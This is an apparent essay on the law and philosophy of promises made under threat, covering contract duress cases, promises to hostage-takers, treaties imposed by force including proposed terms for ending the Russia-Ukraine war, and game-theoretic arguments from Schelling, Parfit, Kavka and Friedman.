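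The difference between void and voidable matters more to third parties than to the mugger and his victim. According to the official comment on the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that American states have widely adopted, a tradable written promise to pay is void if someone signs it at gunpoint, and even an innocent buyer cannot collect on it. If he signs because of a threat to prosecute his son, the promise may be only voidable, and an innocent buyer can then collect.

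The comment is not fully consistent with the *Restatement*, under which a person who signs at gunpoint has made a voidable contract, because nobody physically moved her hand. The Privy Council also declared Barton's deeds void so far as they concerned him, although he had read and signed them. Judges seem to use "void" rather than "voidable" when the threat is especially grave, regardless of the theory of consent.

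The *Restatement* has a separate rule for threats made by someone outside the contract. The victim may cancel unless the other party acted in good faith, had no reason to know of the threat, and either gave something of value or materially relied on the agreement. This rule deals sensibly with Pufendorf's case of a bandit who forces a traveller to promise money to the bandit's innocent sister. If she gave nothing and did not rely on the promise, the traveller can cancel it and she is no worse off. If she lent him money in return, he must repay her and pursue the bandit for his loss.

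A debt collector who buys the mugger's claim is in a weaker position than someone who buys a negotiable note. He generally acquires only the mugger's rights, so the victim can use the threat as a defense against him too.

### Standing by the promise afterwards

A victim of duress can lose the power to cancel the contract. Lord Diplock said that the victim's consent stands if he approves it, in words or by conduct, once the pressure no longer affects him. Lawyers call this approval ratification or affirmation.

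In *North Ocean Shipping v Hyundai* (1979), a shipyard demanded an extra 10 per cent for a tanker after the dollar fell in value. The buyers had no duty to pay it, but they needed the ship for a valuable charter and gave in. The judge agreed that this was economic duress. The buyers still lost, because they took delivery, made their last payment without protest and waited about eight months before asking for the money back. The UK Supreme Court describes a similar Canadian case, in which a manager confronted an employee without warning and made him sign for a client's debt when the employee had good reason to fear for his job. The Ontario court would have released him from the debt if not for his later conduct.

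Ratification resembles Grotius's rule that an unjust victor may keep what he extorted only if the other side later gives new and free consent. It is fair to expect a business to complain promptly, since the other party may be relying on the deal to make plans. A released hostage who still fears the kidnapper's friends remains under pressure, so her silence is weaker evidence of consent.

### Threats to do something lawful

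In *Times Travel*, the airline did not threaten to do anything unlawful. Times Travel was a small family agency in Birmingham that sold little except tickets on Pakistan International Airlines, the only airline then flying directly between Britain and Pakistan. By 2012 many agents were suing the airline for unpaid commission or threatening to. That September the airline gave notice ending Times Travel's contract and cut its fortnightly allocation of tickets from 300 to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. The airline offered a new contract under which the agency would give up its claims. It refused to let one of the agency's directors take a draft away to study and show to a lawyer, and the agency signed.

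The airline was entitled to end the contract and to cut the agency's ticket allocation. The trial judge later found that the airline had owed the agency basic commission but had genuinely believed it was no longer payable. The agency's claim was for about £1.2 million before interest.

All five Supreme Court judges ruled against the agency, though they agreed that a threat to do something lawful can sometimes be duress. Lord Burrows pointed out that blackmailers commonly threaten lawful acts, such as telling the police about a crime. He thought it would be very odd if such a threat could send the blackmailer to prison but could not undo a contract.

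Lord Hodge, writing for four of the five, found two kinds of case in which English courts had given relief. In the first, someone exploits knowledge of a crime. In *Williams v Bayley* (1866), a son had forged his father's signature on promissory notes, and the bank's representatives implied to the father that the son might be transported for life. The father took on the debt, and the House of Lords released him. In the second, a wrongdoer uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre his victim into giving up a claim against him. In *Borrelli v Ting* (2010), the former head of a collapsed company withheld information from its liquidators and used forgery and false evidence to block a scheme they needed to obtain funds. With a court deadline approaching, the liquidators agreed not to pursue him.

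Lord Burrows would have gone further and treated a demand that someone give up a claim as duress if the person making it did not genuinely believe he had a defence and had deliberately made the other party more vulnerable to the demand. The airline had made the agency more vulnerable, but it believed it had a defence. Lord Hodge thought the agency would have lost even if the airline had not believed this. He regarded cutting the tickets as hard bargaining by a monopolist, and English law has no general duty to bargain in good faith and no rule against unequal bargaining power.

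Their disagreement is partly about the baseline. The agency had no right to a new contract, so the proposal was an offer when compared with what the airline owed it for the future. But the agency had a right to its past commission, and the airline was using the new contract to avoid paying it. Lord Hodge's rule makes it easier for businesses to know where they stand, but it also lets a monopolist escape a debt it knows it owes. He left the control of monopolies to Parliament.

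Two years later, in *Law Debenture v Ukraine*, the Supreme Court recognised a further kind of lawful-act duress. Russia was seeking repayment of $3 billion in Ukrainian bonds, and Ukraine argued that it had issued them because Russia threatened it with force. As Garske recounts, the court refused to rule for Russia without a trial. It held that threats to a state's citizens or soldiers can in principle be duress of the person. It reached this conclusion without judging whether Russia had acted unlawfully, since English courts generally do not rule on the legality of a foreign state's acts. The court relied on an earlier case in which Iraq had threatened to use a company's employees as human shields unless the company signed a settlement.

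The High Court of Australia has not decided whether lawful threats can be duress. In most recent Australian judgments on the point, courts have considered whether the pressure was out of proportion to a legitimate interest. An English case from 1939 shows the appeal of this test. A bookmaker could properly threaten to report a customer's unpaid bets to Tattersalls, a betting authority, but not to the customer's social club, where the report would only injure him. Garske prefers Lord Hodge's standard, under which a lawful threat is duress if the threatener behaved so reprehensibly that enforcing the agreement would be unconscionable. He argues that tests of proportion and bad faith both leave out how the threatener put the victim in that position. He accepts that "unconscionable" means little apart from the decided cases, but thinks the same is true of related rules that courts apply without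 much trouble.

### Pufendorf's argument revived

Kiener and Patterson (2026), in *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, look for a principle behind these decisions in Pufendorf's claim that a robber makes himself incapable of acquiring a right. On their account, someone who obtains consent improperly disqualifies himself from relying on it, even though the other person gave it deliberately. They compare him to a police officer who may not use a confession he obtained by torture, whatever the suspect's state of mind.

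They begin from the philosopher Stephen Darwall's idea that to claim a right is to demand something of a particular person as owed to you. They argue that nobody has the authority to make such a demand unless he treated the other person as entitled to make her own decisions. A coercer used the victim's fear to control her, so he cannot consistently hold her to account as a free partner to the agreement. The victim may insist on his disqualification or waive it, and they liken waiving it to forgiveness. This explains ratification well. The victim makes one choice under threat and another after the threat is over, and the second can restore the authority that the coercer lost.

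Kiener and Patterson use two examples from the philosopher Tom Dougherty to show that the victim's feelings cannot determine whether a threat invalidates consent. A man wants to get into the VIP area of a struggling nightclub. In one case, he threatens to stop coming, which would cost the club $1,000. In the other, he threatens to spread false rumours that would cost it the same amount. The owner gives in both times, under equal pressure, but only the second threat invalidates his consent.

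They also object to the requirement that the victim had no reasonable alternative. In their example, a manufacturer needs to replace a failed machine part to meet the deadline on a government contract, and its regular supplier demands five times the normal price. Paying would harm the company about as much as missing the deadline, so refusing would be a reasonable alternative, yet they think the supplier has coerced it. They would instead ask whether the victim had an adequate legal remedy, and they would expect more from a company with lawyers than from a consumer.

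The example is a doubtful case of duress, because the supplier did not break the machine and, as far as the example shows, had no duty to sell the part. An English court following Lord Hodge would probably call this hard bargaining. A New Zealand court took that view in *Dold v Murphy*, where the owner of 6.2 per cent of a company refused to join a $112 million sale until his two partners each gave him $2 million extra. One of the partners sued to recover his share of the money and lost.

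*Austin Instrument v Loral* (1971) is a better example for Kiener and Patterson. A supplier already under contract threatened to stop deliveries that the buyer needed for government work. The buyer agreed to pay more, and New York's highest court found that it had done so under duress. The supplier could have asked for a high price at the start, but not once the buyer depended on its promise.

The disqualification theory explains why a threatener cannot enforce a promise, but it explains less well which threats disqualify him. Kiener and Patterson say this depends on the relationship, so a trustee may not apply even mild pressure to a beneficiary, while two companies may bargain hard. That is sensible, but a judge in a case like *Times Travel* would still have to decide what companies may do to each other. The theory also needs an addition to cover the bandit's sister, because she has done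 nothing to disqualify herself, yet the *Restatement* lets the traveller cancel a promise for which she gave nothing in return.

### Rescue at sea

A captain whose ship is drifting towards rocks may have to accept whatever terms the crew of the only tug in sight demand. Like Chwang's diabetic, he would be worse off if such promises did not bind, so courts uphold salvage agreements if their terms are fair. In 1898 the US Supreme Court enforced a contract to pay $22,000 for refloating the stranded steamship *Elfrida*, after finding no fraud or unfair pressure.

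Courts sometimes refuse to enforce the price a captain agrees to pay for rescue at sea. In *The Port Caledonia and the Anna* (1903), a tug master demanded £1,000 from a captain in danger before he would provide a rope. The captain agreed, but the court later cut the sum to £200. The International Convention on Salvage of 1989 likewise allows courts to annul or change a contract made under the influence of danger if its terms are inequitable.

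The tug master still received £200 because he had performed a real service and had not caused the danger. A mugger gets nothing, however modest his demand. The UK Supreme Court warns that salvage may depend on special rules of maritime law, so these cases may not apply on land. But they match Hume's view that a wounded man owes his surgeon a suitable fee. Chwang left open what the diabetic owes a shopkeeper who exploits his need by raising the price. The salvage rule suggests that he owes a fair price but not the inflated one.

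### Promises to hostage-takers

On 11 October 1972, two prisoners in the Washington, D.C. jail, Frank Gorham and Otis Wilkerson, used a smuggled pistol to take over a cellblock. They and other inmates seized eleven officers. The city's director of corrections, Kenneth Hardy, went in three and a half hours later, and they captured him too. Over the next twelve hours inmates held a pistol to his head, put a noose around his neck and beat him with a hammer and a metal chair leg. He eventually signed a note they gave him, promising that there would be no reprisals, that he would not "bring any court action against any of the inmates", and that the inmates would stay where they were until any court proceedings.

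The authorities regained control. Two weeks after the uprising, Gorham and Wilkerson escaped by sawing through the window bars and climbing down knotted bedsheets. Prosecutors later charged them with kidnapping and other crimes. After their convictions they appealed, arguing among other things that Hardy's note barred the prosecution.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *United States of America v. Frank Gorham, Jr* (1975), mainly for reasons unrelated to the beating. The court held first that Hardy had not promised immunity. He had testified that he was thinking of the recent uprising at Attica prison in New York, and meant only that staff would not beat the men, lock them down permanently or lengthen their time in jail by taking away credit for good behaviour. The court also held that he could not have granted immunity, since that power depends on legislation and he had charge only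 of the prisoners' custody. It cited a case in which a judge who was under no threat had granted a witness immunity without legal authority, and the grant had no effect.

The judges turned to contract law only afterward, as further support. A promise not to prosecute would have been voidable for duress. It would also have lacked consideration, which is something given in return that common-law courts usually require before they enforce a promise. The inmates had given up no constitutional right and had offered only to do what they already had a duty to do. The same rule would make a promise to the mail-in mugger unenforceable, because he offers his victim nothing but her life. Hobbes counted the captive's life as a benefit for which he could owe a ransom, but a modern court does not let a person charge for refraining from murder. Finally, the judges thought that bargains to prevent a prosecution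 were against public policy.

As a last resort, the prisoners argued that the jury should have seen the note so that it could acquit them as a matter of conscience. The court thought the note would only have confused the jury.

*Gorham* is therefore weaker authority on coerced promises than it first appears, because the prisoners would have lost even if Hardy had signed freely. The judges also did not decide whether he had to keep the promises that were within his power. He had a duty not to let staff beat the inmates regardless of what he signed, but he might otherwise have been free to lock them down. The jail moved Gorham and Wilkerson to a maximum-security area after the uprising, which seems contrary to the note's last sentence. The judges mentioned the move but did not consider whether it broke a promise.

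*United States v. McBride* (1983), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, comes closer to testing whether a promise made under threat is binding. In September 1982, a group demanded $15 million from Gulf Oil, claiming to have hidden more than ten bombs at a Texas plant and others elsewhere. Searchers found five. The FBI then arrested John McBride in Colorado, along with Jill Bird, whom he called his wife. He offered to tell the agents everything if the government dropped the charges against her.

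Patrick Murphy, a federal prosecutor in Colorado, believed that more bombs might go off at any moment, so he drafted an agreement. He consulted a colleague in Houston, who told him to go ahead but added, by Murphy's account, that no court would enforce a deal made under such pressure. McBride talked to the agents until nearly three in the morning and later passed a lie-detector test. There were no more bombs. Murphy decided that McBride had kept his side of the agreement and asked the court to dismiss the complaint against Bird, but prosecutors in Houston then indicted her.

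The judge rejected most of the government's excuses. She found that McBride had not lied, and that he had given consideration by surrendering his right not to incriminate himself. But she found duress, even though McBride had threatened nobody during the negotiations, because the original letter was still frightening everyone and he was benefiting from it. She held that the threat counted even though the people in danger were Texans and not the prosecutor. She quoted a Colorado test requiring that the threat "actually subjugated the mind and will" of the victim. That test fits her facts badly, because Murphy had rejected changes that McBride's lawyer proposed, telephoned colleagues and made what he called one of his hardest decisions.

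She also held that Murphy had ratified the agreement. The danger was over by the time he asked for the dismissal, and he wrote that he was doing so to fulfil the government's obligation. Ratification would normally have made a contract between private parties binding. She still refused to enforce the agreement, reasoning that nobody may threaten innocent citizens to extract a promise from the government and then use the courts to claim immunity.

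Her reasoning is awkward, because she treated the duress as cured and then relied on it again. A better explanation is that ratification works only when the person who ratifies is free to overlook the wrong. The owners of a ship can accept a bad bargain, since they are the ones who pay for it. Murphy had been under great pressure himself, but the bombs threatened people in Texas, and it is not clear that he could forgive that threat on their behalf.

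## Treaties imposed by force, from the classical rule to 2026

A state that signs a peace treaty after losing a war also makes a promise under threat, often a threat to the lives of its whole population. Private law had released people from contracts they made out of fear since Roman times, but international law held defeated states to their treaties until the twentieth century.

### The envoy and the army

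Under the classical rule, a treaty was void if the victor had obtained it by threatening an envoy's life, but binding if the ruler had signed it to save the capital from the victor's army. Colonial powers relied on this rule when they threatened China with invasion and obtained privileges in more than a hundred of its ports.

The rule cannot depend on how frightened the signatory was, since a ruler whose city is about to burn may be more afraid than an envoy facing a dagger. The eighteenth-century Genevan jurist Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui gave the usual reason for the rule, arguing that if a state could not count on its enemy to keep a peace treaty, it would have no reason to negotiate and could feel safe only after destroying the enemy completely (Rasmussen, *Lawful Ends to Unlawful Wars*, 2025). Cancelling treaties extorted from envoys had little effect, because a victor could still get a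 valid treaty by other means, but cancelling those imposed on states would have invalidated many of Europe's borders.

Grotius had accepted this reasoning for formally declared wars. More surprisingly, Pufendorf had too. He thought that a robber gains no right by threats, but he denied that a state could escape a peace treaty by pleading fear. The difference makes sense only if the victor is not like a robber, and lawyers of the time regarded war between sovereigns as a legitimate way to settle a dispute, somewhat like a lawsuit.

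### From the League of Nations to Prague

States gave up that view of war in stages. The Covenant of the League of Nations (1919) required members to try arbitration or an inquiry before going to war over a dispute, and then to wait three months. After that they could still fight lawfully. Sixty-two countries eventually ratified the Pact of Paris (1928), which renounced war as an instrument of national policy. It is hard to see how a state can gain rights by threatening an attack it may not lawfully make.

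Japan tested the new principle in 1931 by occupying Manchuria, where it set up a puppet state. The United States announced that it would not recognise any change in legal rights brought about in breach of the Pact. In 1932 the League's assembly declared that League members had a duty not to recognise treaties brought about by such a breach.

In September 1938, Britain and France agreed at Munich that Czechoslovakia must give Germany its Sudetenland border region. In the early hours of 15 March 1939, Hitler received the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, in Berlin and told him that German troops would march in that morning. Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague. Hácha, who was 66 and in poor health, collapsed, and Hitler's doctor revived him with an injection. Before dawn, Hácha signed a declaration placing the fate of the Czech people in Hitler's hands.

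Lawyers have since cited Hácha's case as coercion of both the negotiator and the state, and it shows how poorly the classical rule separated the two. The Germans bullied Hácha himself, but the threat that seems to have broken him was to bomb Prague, which was a threat against his country. Roman jurists thought parents fear for their children, and a president may fear for his capital in the same way.

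In 1945 the United Nations Charter prohibited states from threatening or using force against one another, except in self-defence or with the authority of the Security Council.

### What the Vienna Convention makes void

Article 51 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) kept the old rule about negotiators, under which a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by acts or threats against its representative. Article 52 reversed the old rule about states by making a treaty void if it was obtained by the threat or use of force in violation of the UN Charter's principles.

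The choice of "void" was deliberate, although two of the lawyers who prepared drafts for the UN, Gerald Fitzmaurice and Humphrey Waldock, wanted such treaties to be voidable, so that only the victim could cancel them. Their predecessor, Hersch Lauterpacht, had wanted them void whatever the victim did afterwards, and his view prevailed. A coerced state therefore cannot ratify its treaty by keeping quiet, although it could sign a new one once it was free. Contract law is less protective, and shipowners who complain too late about a coerced bargain may still be bound by it.

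The rule can work against the victim, because Article 44 does not allow the favorable terms of a coerced treaty to be separated from the rest. Gregory Fox points out in *A Legal Framework for a Russia-Ukraine Peace Agreement* that if Ukraine signed a coerced treaty containing security guarantees and compensation, those terms would fail along with the concessions.

Under an exception in Article 75, a state that started an unlawful war cannot use the Convention to escape treaty obligations that result from lawful measures against its aggression. Germany could not have escaped its obligations after 1945 by arguing that it had accepted them out of fear. Rasmussen argues that the exception covers only measures that comply with the Charter, so a victim that went beyond lawful self-defence might lose the benefit of the terms it imposed.

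The modern rule therefore resembles Locke's, under which a defeated aggressor could also owe compensation. Defeat was no less frightening in 1900 than in 1969, but by 1969 states had decided that starting a war was a wrong. This supports the view that a promiser is released because the threatener acted wrongly, not because the promiser was afraid.

### Why economic pressure does not count

At the 1968–69 conference that settled the Convention's text, the Soviet bloc and many developing countries wanted "force" to include economic and political pressure. Most industrial democracies disagreed. Poor countries sign many of their trade and loan agreements under some economic pressure, and delegates already worried that governments would falsely claim coercion to escape inconvenient treaties. The delegates compromised by limiting Article 52 to armed force and adopting a separate, nonbinding declaration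 condemning pressure of any kind.

Within ten years, English judges were moving the other way and accepting economic pressure as duress in contracts. They could do so because a court was always available to judge the pressure, whereas states usually have to agree before an international court can judge them. Still, the distinction between armed and economic pressure is hard to defend as fair, since a naval blockade can void a treaty while an equally ruinous refusal to trade cannot.

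### Iceland and the Royal Navy

The International Court of Justice considered a claim of coercion in *Fisheries Jurisdiction (United Kingdom v. Iceland)* (1973). In 1958 Iceland had claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 12 miles from its coast, and Britain had sent warships to protect its trawlers. In a 1961 settlement, Britain accepted the limit and Iceland agreed that either side could take any dispute about a further extension to the Court. When Iceland announced a 50-mile limit, Britain sued. Iceland refused to appear, but its foreign minister wrote that the two governments had made the agreement while the Royal Navy "had been using force" against the 12-mile limit.

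The judges treated this as a "veiled charge of duress". They agreed that a treaty concluded under the threat or use of force is void, but held that they could not act on a vague accusation without evidence. The record of the negotiations suggested that the two governments had bargained as equals. Iceland had first proposed arbitration, and for about two months had resisted letting either side go to the Court alone. It had also registered the agreement with the United Nations.

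The Court remarked that Iceland had already enjoyed its side of the bargain, since Britain had recognised the limit and withdrawn its trawlers over three years. This answered Iceland's separate argument that circumstances had changed, but it would not answer a claim of real coercion, because a void treaty stays void even if the coerced state benefited from it. The finding of free negotiation is also weaker than it sounds, since the judges relied on records that Britain had supplied and nobody appeared for Iceland to dispute them. Even so, a state pleading duress has to support the claim with more than a reference to the other side's navy.

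### A peace signed to avoid destruction

Suppose an invader offers to stop if its victim gives up a province and promises never to join a military alliance. The victim signs because its army is close to collapse. Under Article 52 the treaty is void. An invader who knows this has less reason to accept the promise and more reason to keep fighting, as Burlamaqui feared.

The problem is worse for some treaty terms than for others. An invader that already occupies a province can keep it without a valid treaty, although other countries will not recognise its title. A promise to stay out of alliances, like a promise to post money to a mugger, is worth something only if the victim later keeps it. If the invader cannot rely on that promise, it may prefer to overthrow the government and install a friendlier one.

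Rasmussen replies that the rule prevents wars by making conquest less profitable, and that giving in often fails anyway. He cites the Minsk agreements of 2014 and 2015, in which Ukraine made political concessions after Russia seized Crimea and backed separatists in the east. Russia invaded again in 2022. He adds that the invader has a duty to stop fighting whatever the treaty's status, but this duty does little for the victim, since an invader who cared about it would not have invaded. Rasmussen concedes that the rule may prolong some wars.

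The evidence that the rule deters wars is suggestive. Rasmussen examined 55 peace agreements made since 1945 and found only three in which a victim even arguably gave an aggressor legal title to territory. Such transfers were common before 1945. But wars of conquest became rarer for other reasons too, and Rasmussen does not claim that his figures prove cause and effect. No international body has declared any of the 55 agreements void for coercion. The 55 include the Moscow Protocol, which the Soviet Union forced on Czechoslovakia's leaders after invading in August 1968, between the two sessions of the conference on the Vienna Convention. The Soviet government repudiated the protocol as unlawful about twenty years later.

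A void promise may also benefit the side that extorted it, because the other side may choose to keep it. In 1981 Iran released its American hostages under agreements with the United States. After the release, the Justice Department advised that the agreements were probably void for coercion, but President Reagan decided to honour them. A captor may therefore count on a state to keep a void promise, though with much less confidence than if the captor had a right to performance.

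### The proposed terms for Ukraine

Lawyers have applied these rules to the proposals for ending Russia's war against Ukraine. Rasmussen thinks a treaty giving Russia land in return for peace would be void, as would one that bound Ukraine to neutrality or disarmament. A ceasefire that left both sides' legal claims untouched would probably be lawful, because it would only require what the law already requires. If Ukraine won, it could lawfully impose terms on Russia.

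Much of the disagreement is about the words "procured by". EJIL: Talk!'s *Red lines in a grey zone*, a blog post that grew out of a conference in April 2026, distinguishes two readings. The broader one makes a treaty void if the invasion significantly influenced the victim's decision to sign. The narrower one, which the post favours, requires that the victim was too powerless to resist signing. On that reading, Ukraine could make valid concessions, since it has been able to refuse several proposals, but only if it has a meaningful part in settling the terms and a choice whether to accept them.

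The narrow reading fits the limited practice of states, but it resembles the "overborne will" theory that English judges abandoned. Most people who are threatened, including mugging victims, can refuse. The narrow reading also favours an invader who leaves its victim just enough strength to refuse. The post sensibly warns against inferring coercion merely from a treaty's bad terms, but in Ukraine's case there is plenty of other evidence of force.

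Joel Bella's *Peace Is Made in War* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) makes a more basic objection. It discusses President Trump's 28-point plan, under which Ukraine would commit in its constitution not to join NATO. Bella argues that Article 52 protects a state's consent but does not prescribe what the state may consent to. Ukraine's constitution requires a referendum before any change of territory. If Ukrainians voted to give up land to end the war, foreign lawyers who called the treaty void would be overruling that vote in order to protect Ukrainians' freedom to choose.

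Bella is right that the rule takes an option away from the victim. But a vote for the treaty would show only that Ukrainians preferred it to more bombing, much as the mugger's victim prefers promising to being shot, not that Russia had gained a right. Even a voidable treaty would not give Ukrainians what Bella wants for them, because Russia would know they could cancel it later.

One way to avoid this difficulty is to stop the fighting before negotiating a treaty. Rasmussen argues that the longer a ceasefire lasts and the fainter the threat of renewed war, the less plausible it is that force procured a later agreement. Bella answers that a ceasefire still involves a threat, since the war may resume if talks fail. Both can be right, because Rasmussen's clearest example involves decades of quiet, with friendly governments on both sides, and few negotiators can wait that long.

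Another way is for the Security Council to endorse the treaty, as it did with the second Minsk agreement. Rasmussen thinks this could save political concessions but not a formal transfer of territory, which breaks a rule that even the Council cannot set aside. This is uncomfortable because Russia can veto a resolution condemning its own treaty and vote for one approving it. Ukraine also could not easily take the matter to the International Court of Justice, because neither country accepts the Court's jurisdiction over such disputes without specific consent.

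The United States has also put pressure on Ukraine. The website Just Security considered whether a deal over Ukraine's minerals would be void if Washington had obtained it by exploiting Russia's invasion. Much like Pufendorf's armed guide, the United States did not create the threat, so it could charge for its help, though the price might still be exploitative.

Russia and Ukraine have not yet agreed on a peace treaty whose validity could be disputed. Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026 and agreed on a large prisoner exchange, but made no progress on a ceasefire, territory or security guarantees, according to Xinhua's *No Russia-U.S.-Ukraine talks by year-end* (2026). A Ukrainian delegate said afterwards that a deal was possible before the new year (Meduza, *Ukrainian negotiator says peace talks with Russia could produce a deal*, 2026).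 On 7 December the Kremlin said it had no plans for another three-way round in 2026. European governments have meanwhile proposed separate working groups on territory and on monitoring a ceasefire (Nowakowsky, *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks*, 2026).

### Who promises for a whole people

Unlike a mugger's victim, who promises her own money, Hácha promised the obedience of millions of people who had not been asked. A referendum would partly meet this objection, but the people living in a surrendered province might have voted against the surrender, and their children would not have voted at all. The claim that a treaty binds those children is even harder to defend if their parents voted with an army at the border.

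A people facing annihilation with no means of resistance would meet even the narrow test for coercion. Lawyers who disagree about Ukraine, which can still fight, should therefore agree that a treaty forced on such a people would not bind them. But these people also have the most to gain if their attacker believes their promise. Under the classical rule, they could make a legally binding one. The modern rule denies them this to discourage future invasions, so the burden falls on people the rule has already failed to protect.

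## Whether it pays to be bound, from Schelling to 2025

A people facing a stronger enemy might be safer if it could make a promise the enemy would believe, and so might a single captive. The American economist Thomas Schelling (1980) described such a captive in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. A kidnapper would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to keep quiet, and both would be better off if the kidnapper could rely on his word. But the kidnapper knows that once the prisoner is free, he will have every reason to go to the police.

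### The right to be sued

Schelling noticed that textbooks list the right to be sued among the legal privileges of a company. The right is useful because few people would lend money to a company they could not sue. A captive is in a similar position to such a company if no court will enforce his promises. He is glad of that rule after his release, but while captive he might have wanted the kidnapper to be able to sue him.

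Schelling suggested that the prisoner could get out by giving the kidnapper something to blackmail him with. He can confess to something he has already done or, if he has nothing to confess, do something compromising in front of the kidnapper. This may well keep the prisoner quiet, but only because the kidnapper can still hurt him after his release. He is then like the victim of a mugger who can find her again next week, and his promise adds nothing. Schelling was interested in whether one person can rely on another's future conduct, and a moral duty is only one possible reason for relying on it.

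In a footnote, Schelling also gave the case against being able to bind yourself. A secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how he voted, which makes it harder to sell his vote but also protects him from coercion, since a bully cannot check whether his threat worked. Likewise, a person whose promises nobody would believe is in more danger once kidnapped, but kidnappers have less reason to choose her.

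### The stranded driver and the toxin

The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave a peaceful version of the captive's problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A driver's car breaks down in a desert at midnight, and the only other motorist stops. The driver offers a large reward for a lift home, but cannot pay until they get there. The driver always does what is best for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly. He knows he will not pay, because once he is home, paying would only make him poorer. The other motorist can tell that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert.

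Parfit's driver would have done better if he had been someone who keeps promises even when breaking them would be better for him. On a theory that people should always do what is best for themselves, he should therefore have become such a person if he could. Parfit thought this did not settle whether paying would be rational when the time came.

The motorist has threatened nobody, so the driver is in the position of Chwang's diabetic, and most people would say that he owes the reward. Replacing the motorist with a kidnapper hardly changes the promiser's own calculation, since he still gets home alive if he is trusted and may die otherwise. As with Hume's surgeon and robber, the difference is in what the reward encourages other people to do.

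In 1983 the American philosopher Gregory Kavka raised a further difficulty with his toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you very ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A machine will detect whether you have the intention, and if you do, the money will reach your bank in the morning, whether or not you later drink. By the afternoon you will either have the money or not, so drinking will gain you nothing. Kavka thought that someone who knows this cannot intend to drink, because people cannot form an intention just to be rewarded for having it.

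A captive whose kidnapper is good at reading faces has much the same problem as Kavka's drinker. The kidnapper will release her if she sincerely intends to pay, but once she is free she will have no selfish reason to pay. If she believes that her promise binds her, she has a reason to follow through, which the drinker lacks, and so she can sincerely intend to pay. Believing that coerced promises bind may therefore be useful to her, but that does not make the belief true, and she cannot easily adopt it at gunpoint just because it is useful.

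The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed with Kavka. In "Assure and Threaten" (1994), he argued that it can be rational to carry out an intention if forming it and acting on it leaves you better off than never having formed it. In Kavka's example, a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. By the same reasoning, a captive who pays $100 and lives is better off than one who could promise nothing and died. But in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier had argued that rational people would not willingly keep bargains whose terms depend on coercion, because being ready to keep them would invite more coercion.

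### What a mugger can do with a cheque

In *Should Contracts Made Under Duress be Enforceable?*, the economist David Friedman imagines a mugger who demands $100 from a man carrying too little cash, so the man offers a cheque. The man prefers paying $100 to dying, and the mugger prefers $100 to killing him, so both would gain from the deal. But the law lets the man stop payment when he gets home. Knowing this, the mugger will either refuse the cheque or take it, kill the man and cash it before the bank learns of his death.

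Friedman thinks courts should not enforce the cheque, because enforcement would almost certainly produce many more muggings and make each one only slightly less harmful. His conclusion depends on the first effect outweighing the second.

Some invented figures show how the two effects combine. Suppose courts refuse to enforce promises to muggers, and muggers attack 100 people without cash each year and kill 10 of them. If a death counts as 1,000 units of harm and the fright of an attack as 20, the average harm per attack is 120 units, 100 from deaths and 20 from fright, and the yearly total is 12,000.

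Now suppose courts enforce the promises. Muggers kill only 2 victims in every 100, but victims also lose money, which adds 10 units of harm per attack. The average harm falls to 20 + 20 + 10, or 50. Anyone already facing a gun is much better off under this rule. But the total harm is lower only if there are fewer than 240 attacks, because 240 × 50 is 12,000.

| Rule | Attacks a year | Deaths | Total harm |
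|---|---|---|---|
| Promises void | 100 | 10 | 12,000 |
| Promises enforced | 100 | 2 | 5,000 |
| Promises enforced | 240 | 4.8 | 12,000 |
| Promises enforced | 300 | 6 | 15,000 |
| Promises enforced | 500 | 10 | 25,000 |

Enforcement reduces total harm only if the number of attacks grows by a smaller factor than the harm per attack shrinks, which here is 120/50, or 2.4. Between 240 and 500 attacks, enforcement still saves lives but increases total harm, because more people are attacked. Someone who cared only about deaths would put the break-even point at 500. So even people who had the figures Paley lacked could disagree about the rule, because they could weigh a death against a fright differently.

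The calculation is different for prisoners of war. A few centuries ago, captors often let prisoners walk about unguarded if they promised not to escape. Some even went home after promising not to rejoin their army until their side had exchanged them for a prisoner of equal rank. Friedman reasons that this practice, called parole, made war a little less burdensome and so perhaps slightly more common, but spared captives and captors a great deal of hardship. He thinks its breakdown during the Napoleonic Wars probably made the world worse.

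Friedman's hardest case is the Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet, who gave up power to an elected government under an agreement that protected him from prosecution. Honouring such an agreement weakens the deterrent against crimes by dictators, but breaking it discourages later dictators from giving up power. Both effects may be large, and Friedman does not say which is larger.

### Real threats and bluffs

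Other economic writers have asked whether the threatener would really have carried out the threat. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, in *The Law of Duress and the Economics of Credible Threats* (2003; published in a law journal in 2004), studied a seller who threatens to break a contract unless the buyer pays more. They argued that courts should enforce the new price whenever the threat was credible, meaning that the seller would have gained by carrying it out.

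For example, suppose a workshop has agreed to build a machine for $100,000. The machine is worth $150,000 to the buyer, and the workshop expects to spend $80,000 on it. Then its costs rise to $130,000. If it breaks the contract, it must pay the buyer $20,000 in damages. In the model, a threat to break the contract is credible if C − p > D, where C is the seller's new cost, p is the agreed price and D is what a breach would cost the seller. The workshop's threat is credible because it would lose $30,000 by delivering at the old price and $20,000 by breaking the contract.

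The buyer cannot get the machine at the old price. If she agrees to pay $20,000 extra, the workshop loses only $10,000, and she gains $30,000 instead of the $20,000 she would get in damages. But if courts will later cancel the extra payment on grounds of duress, the workshop has no reason to accept her promise. It will break the contract, and the rule meant to protect her will leave her $10,000 worse off.

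The result changes if the workshop is bluffing. Suppose its costs are still $80,000. It would earn $20,000 by delivering at the old price, so it would deliver if the buyer refused to pay more. But she may not know its costs. If she thinks a breach is likely enough, she will pay extra to avoid one, and a court that enforced every such agreement would reward the bluff.

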